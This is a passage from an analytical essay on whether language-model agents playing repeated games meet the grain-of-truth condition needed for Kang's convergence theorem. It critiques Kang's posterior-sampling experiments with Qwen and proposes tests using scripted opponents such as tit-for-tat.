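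The hypothesis also doesn't solve the problem of self-reference, which MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) describes as a major obstacle for any theory of agents inside their world. In the contrary environment, which always shows the color the agent thinks less likely, the one-parameter learner with α = 4 overcorrects after every look, so the colors end up alternating between black and white. On this sequence, the learner's loss is 1.86 per look, compared with 0.69 if it had kept its forecast at 1/2.

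## Language models playing repeated games

The big world hypothesis concerns a learner that is too small for its environment, but it doesn't cover an environment that is also learning about the learner. Language models can face both problems at once. As AI agents start to shop for consumers, one agent's payoff can depend on what other agents do over many rounds. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem and concludes that such agents will reach a Nash equilibrium without special training. This conclusion depends on the agents having a grain of truth, so we need to know whether language models that play each other do.

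### Sampling one opponent and responding to it

Kalai and Lehrer's players maximize their expected payoff under their whole posterior. Kang thinks this describes language models poorly because they produce their answers by random sampling, and instead models them as posterior samplers. In each round, the agent draws one strategy from its posterior over the opponent's possible strategies and plays a best response to it, a method Kang calls posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR). Kang's agents sample from a finite menu of opponent strategies, whereas Leike and colleagues' agents sampled from all programs that use a reflective oracle.

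Sampling costs the agent something, because the opponent it draws may not be the one it faces. If payoffs are scaled so that the discounted total lies between 0 and 1, the agent's expected loss by its own beliefs is at most

D = 1 − Σ p(g)²,

where p(g) is the posterior weight of strategy g. The sum is the chance that two independent draws from the posterior agree. By the agent's own beliefs, the real opponent is one such draw and the sampled opponent is another. When they agree, the agent is playing a best response to the real opponent and loses nothing. When they differ, it loses at most 1. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.18. With ten equally likely strategies it is 0.9, which is nearly useless.

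This bound also counts disagreements between strategies that are equivalent for the agent, meaning that each of its possible plans would earn the same against both from now on. Kang proves a second bound of 2β, where β is the posterior weight on strategies that aren't equivalent to the true one. For example, if the true strategy has weight 0.5, an equivalent one has 0.45 and a non-equivalent one has 0.05, the first bound is 0.545 and the second is 0.1.

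### What the convergence theorem assumes

Kang's result for these agents has four main assumptions:

- **The truth is on the menu.** Each player's menu is finite and gives positive weight to the strategy the opponent actually uses.
- **Play tells the strategies apart.** With probability one, β goes to zero as the game goes on.
- **The game is not MM\*.** This excludes games such as matching pennies, where Norman showed that the conflict between learning and optimizing remains. The convergence proof never uses this assumption, which only limits the games Kang considers.
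- **The agent carries out the plan it selects.** It doesn't switch to a different plan in the next round.

As in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, play eventually comes close to the play of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the continuation game, but there is no bound on how long this takes. The first assumption makes the players' forecasts converge to the true probabilities of play, and the second makes sampling nearly as good as a best response.

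Kang proves a weaker theorem for agents that predict only the opponent's next move, as in social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2023) introduced this method, which first asks the model what the other player will do next, then asks for the best move given that prediction. If every player does this without randomizing and their forecasts merge with the truth, they eventually play a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection, so these agents cannot sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards, while PS-BR agents might.

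### Is the opponent on the menu?

Kang correctly notes that a learning opponent with a fixed prior and a fixed decision rule follows a single strategy even though its behavior keeps changing, because a strategy gives the probability of each action after every history. The first assumption then requires the menu of strategies to include that whole strategy.

Kang proves that against an opponent who remembers only the last k rounds, some best response also needs only the last k rounds, so each plan an agent selects can be simple. But the agent uses the entire history to decide which opponent to respond to. Its actual strategy is therefore usually more complicated than the plans it chooses among, which is the difficulty Nachbar identified.

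Kang's own menu for the prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator loses 5. The menu has eight deterministic strategies. One is the grim strategy, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. Another always defects, and the other six each repeat a fixed cycle, such as cooperating twice and defecting once.

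Suppose Ann and Ben are patient, follow the definition of PS-BR exactly and start with equal weights on the eight strategies. Only the grim strategy rewards cooperation, so Ann cooperates in round 1 only if she draws it. She therefore cooperates with probability 1/8, and no strategy on Ben's menu cooperates in round 1 with that probability.

| | Equal weights | 90% weight on the grim strategy |
|---|---|---|
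| At least one player defects in round 1, then both defect forever | 98.4% | 19% |
| Both cooperate at first, then someone defects and a menu runs out | 1.6% | 18% |
| Both cooperate forever | 0.001% | 63% |

By the end of round 5, at least one player in the middle row has seen a sequence of moves that nothing on the menu could have produced. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero, as it did when Ann's prior omitted Ben's true end date. The theorem doesn't apply to these players, even with a menu chosen to suit it. The outcomes in the table also depend strongly on the prior. Equal weights lead to lasting cooperation in about one run in 83,000.

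### Qwen in five games

Kang tested the theory on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, which played against a copy of itself in three versions. The Base version names an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. The SCoT version predicts the opponent's next move and then chooses. The PS-BR version picks one opponent strategy from a menu, and the program responds to it. The five games were:

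- **Battle of the Sexes:** the players earn something only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one.
- **Prisoner's dilemma:** the payoffs are those given above.
- **Promotions:** two brands each choose a regular price, a promotion or a price war. They do best by taking turns to run promotions.
- **Samaritan's dilemma:** a helper decides whether to help, and a recipient decides whether to work or shirk.
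- **Lemons:** a seller chooses high or low quality, and a buyer decides whether to buy.

Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, then continued after each round with probability 0.75. Kang ran every combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200, giving 220 scored rounds per combination.

The first score counts a round as a success if the players' actions match either an equilibrium of the single round or a chosen cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. All three versions scored 100% in every game, except Base, which scored 0% in Lemons. The score is lenient because it can accept very different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma it accepts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so two players tossing coins would score 50% on average.

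The second score counts only the cooperative path. For this test, Kang described a cooperative strategy in the prompt and told the model to "strongly expect" the other player to follow it. In a third experiment, the prompt omitted the payoffs, so each player had to learn them from its own noisy rewards. The program considered nine possible values for each outcome, always including the correct one. That makes 6,561 possible payoff tables in a game with four outcomes and about 387 million in the promotions game.

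The table gives the share of scored rounds on the cooperative path.

| Game | Base, known payoffs | SCoT, known payoffs | PS-BR, known payoffs | Base, unknown payoffs | SCoT, unknown payoffs | PS-BR, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
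| Samaritan's dilemma | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

A score of 99.5% means one of the 220 rounds was off the path. With unknown payoffs, the lenient score also fell in some games. It was 69.1% for Base, 60.0% for SCoT and 90.5% for PS-BR in the Samaritan's dilemma, and 70.9% for SCoT in the promotions game.

### How much the runs test the theory

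Kang concludes that off-the-shelf reasoning models can reach stable outcomes in repeated games if they infer the opponent's strategy and evaluate long-term plans. But in the PS-BR version, the language model only names one strategy. Ordinary code evaluates the plans, by simulating every candidate reply to that strategy and playing the best one. The other two versions have no such code, so the gap between 0% and 100% shows what the code adds and is little evidence of how well the model reasons about the future.

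The model's task was also easy. The prompt named the strategy to expect, and the other copy had a matching prompt. With known payoffs, a program that ignored the history and always returned the named strategy would presumably score close to 100% too. Kang partly acknowledges this, saying the test is about carrying out a cooperative plan given favorable beliefs, whereas the theorem is about players who acquire accurate beliefs by learning.

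Kang attributes the zeros for Base and SCoT to short-sighted reasoning. This explanation works for SCoT in four of the games, although the SCoT prompt asks which action gives the better result given the predicted move, so a model that follows instructions will tend to give up cooperation. The explanation doesn't work for the Battle of the Sexes, where each player's cooperative action is already the best reply within the round and Kang calculates that no concern for the future is needed to sustain it. A short-sighted agent that expected its opponent to follow the named strategy would follow it too.

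Kang also did not verify the assumptions for the agents that played. Kang shows that the menus satisfy them when the opponent follows the cooperative strategy exactly, but in the runs the opponent was another PS-BR agent. Kang says the menus used in the runs may have been broader than the ones in the proof. In the prisoner's dilemma and Lemons, the cooperative strategy punished a defection for three rounds in the runs but punishes it forever in the proof.

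The program also departs from the theory in two ways. It picks a new opponent strategy every round, but the theorem assumes that the agent carries out the plan it selected. The model is also prompted to give recent rounds more weight because the opponent may have changed its strategy, whereas Bayes' rule gives every round equal weight when the hypotheses are fixed strategies.

Kang also planned a control in which the game has a known last round, to check that cooperation depends on future rounds, but reports no scores for it. The results therefore show that a planner with the right strategy on its list can cooperate with its copy, but they provide little evidence that language models have a grain of truth about each other.

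### Do language models update like Bayesians?

The theorem also assumes that the players update by Bayes' rule. Kang cites several papers as evidence that language models do this, at least approximately, when they learn from examples in a prompt. One of them, *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), uses the martingale property. For data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin tosses, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of its possible next forecasts, weighted by the probability the Bayesian gives each one.

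Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.6 and would raise this to 0.7 after seeing heads. After tails, the forecast must fall to 0.45, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6. If it fell only to 0.55, the average would be 0.64, and no prior could produce these forecasts. The check is useful because the experimenter doesn't need to know the prior. But the test alone is not evidence that models are Bayesian. Kang's literature review describes the paper as offering diagnostics, and the paper predates the model in Kang's experiments by about two years.

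A model's stated beliefs may also not be the ones that guide its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) proposes a test for this. If a rational agent's stated probability is its real belief, its action should carry no further information about the truth. The test involves training one program to predict the truth from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from the probability and the action. If the second predicts better, the action reflects information missing from the stated probability.

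For example, suppose a model reports a 60% chance of illness for each of 200 patients and recommends treatment for half of them. If 80% of the treated patients are ill and only 40% of the others, the model's choices must reflect something that its stated 60% leaves out. Kang reports that Yamin and colleagues found systematic mismatches between beliefs and decisions, and cites this as a reason to drop the assumption that models maximize expected payoff. The finding also raises a doubt about PS-BR, which depends on the strategy names that the model outputs. If those names don't reflect what the model has learned from the game, sampling them is not posterior sampling. Kang scores only the players' actions, so the results don't show whether the names reflect what the model has learned.

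*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that gives an event a probability of 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1, even though the bet would gain an average of 0.8 per unit staked. Such inconsistencies seem to be substantially less common in the most capable models. Weaker models' answers to differently worded questions sometimes seem to express a single underlying belief on inconsistent scales.

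The same paper finds that a model's beliefs change meaningfully while it reasons. A PS-BR agent that queries the model afresh each round might therefore change its beliefs about the opponent without any new evidence. The paper's questions about bets and wording also concern consistency. A consistent model can still be wrong, like the earlier learner that lost money betting on a fair coin.

Direct evidence from repeated games is mixed. Kang reports that SCoT improved coordination in some of the games that Akata and colleagues studied. Kang also notes, from this and other experiments, that language models can cooperate with each other, but that this depends on the opponent and on seemingly minor changes to the prompt. A change of wording that carries no information about the opponent shouldn't affect a Bayesian player. A theory that predicts play from a fixed prior therefore has trouble with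 players whose prior seems to depend on the phrasing.

### An opponent who isn't on the menu

An experimenter could test the grain-of-truth condition by having an agent play a scripted opponent and varying only whether the opponent's strategy is on the agent's menu. Kang did not deliberately leave that strategy off the menu in any run.

A good choice for the opponent is tit-for-tat, which isn't among the eight strategies on Kang's menu for the prisoner's dilemma. In 287 of 288 runs, a patient agent that follows the definition of PS-BR exactly and starts with equal weights defects at some point in the first four rounds. Tit-for-tat responds by defecting, as the grim strategy would. The agent soon becomes certain that it faces the grim strategy, so it defects forever. Its forecasts are then always right, but it earns 0 per round when it could earn 3 by returning to cooperation and accepting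 one loss of 5.

If the menu also includes tit-for-tat as a ninth strategy, an agent that defects early soon has only the grim strategy and tit-for-tat left, with equal weights. It draws tit-for-tat in about half of the following rounds, tries cooperating, and sees the opponent cooperate in return, which the grim strategy would never do after a defection. From then on, it cooperates and earns 3 per round.

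| | Tit-for-tat off the menu | Tit-for-tat on the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's final belief | grim strategy, almost always | tit-for-tat, almost always |
| Forecasts in rounds 190–200 | correct | correct |
| Kang's lenient equilibrium score | 100% | 100% |
| Usual payoff per round | 0 | 3 |

Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the equilibrium score can't detect the missing strategy, and the experimenter would have to compare payoffs. The prompt should not name a strategy to expect, and the program must be able to consider returning to cooperation after a defection. A payoff difference of about 3 per round would show that the missing strategy matters for a PS-BR agent that contains a language model. A much smaller difference would mean that the model departs from Bayes' rule when it chooses strategy names from this menu. Running the Base and SCoT versions against the same opponent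 would show how a language model behaves when no menu limits its replies.

A second scripted opponent could cooperate twice, defect twice and repeat. By round 5 its moves rule out all eight strategies, so an exact Bayesian no longer has a posterior. The language model still has to name one, because Kang's program accepts only names from the menu. The experimenter could record which strategies the model names, and test whether it would choose "none of these" if the menu offered it.
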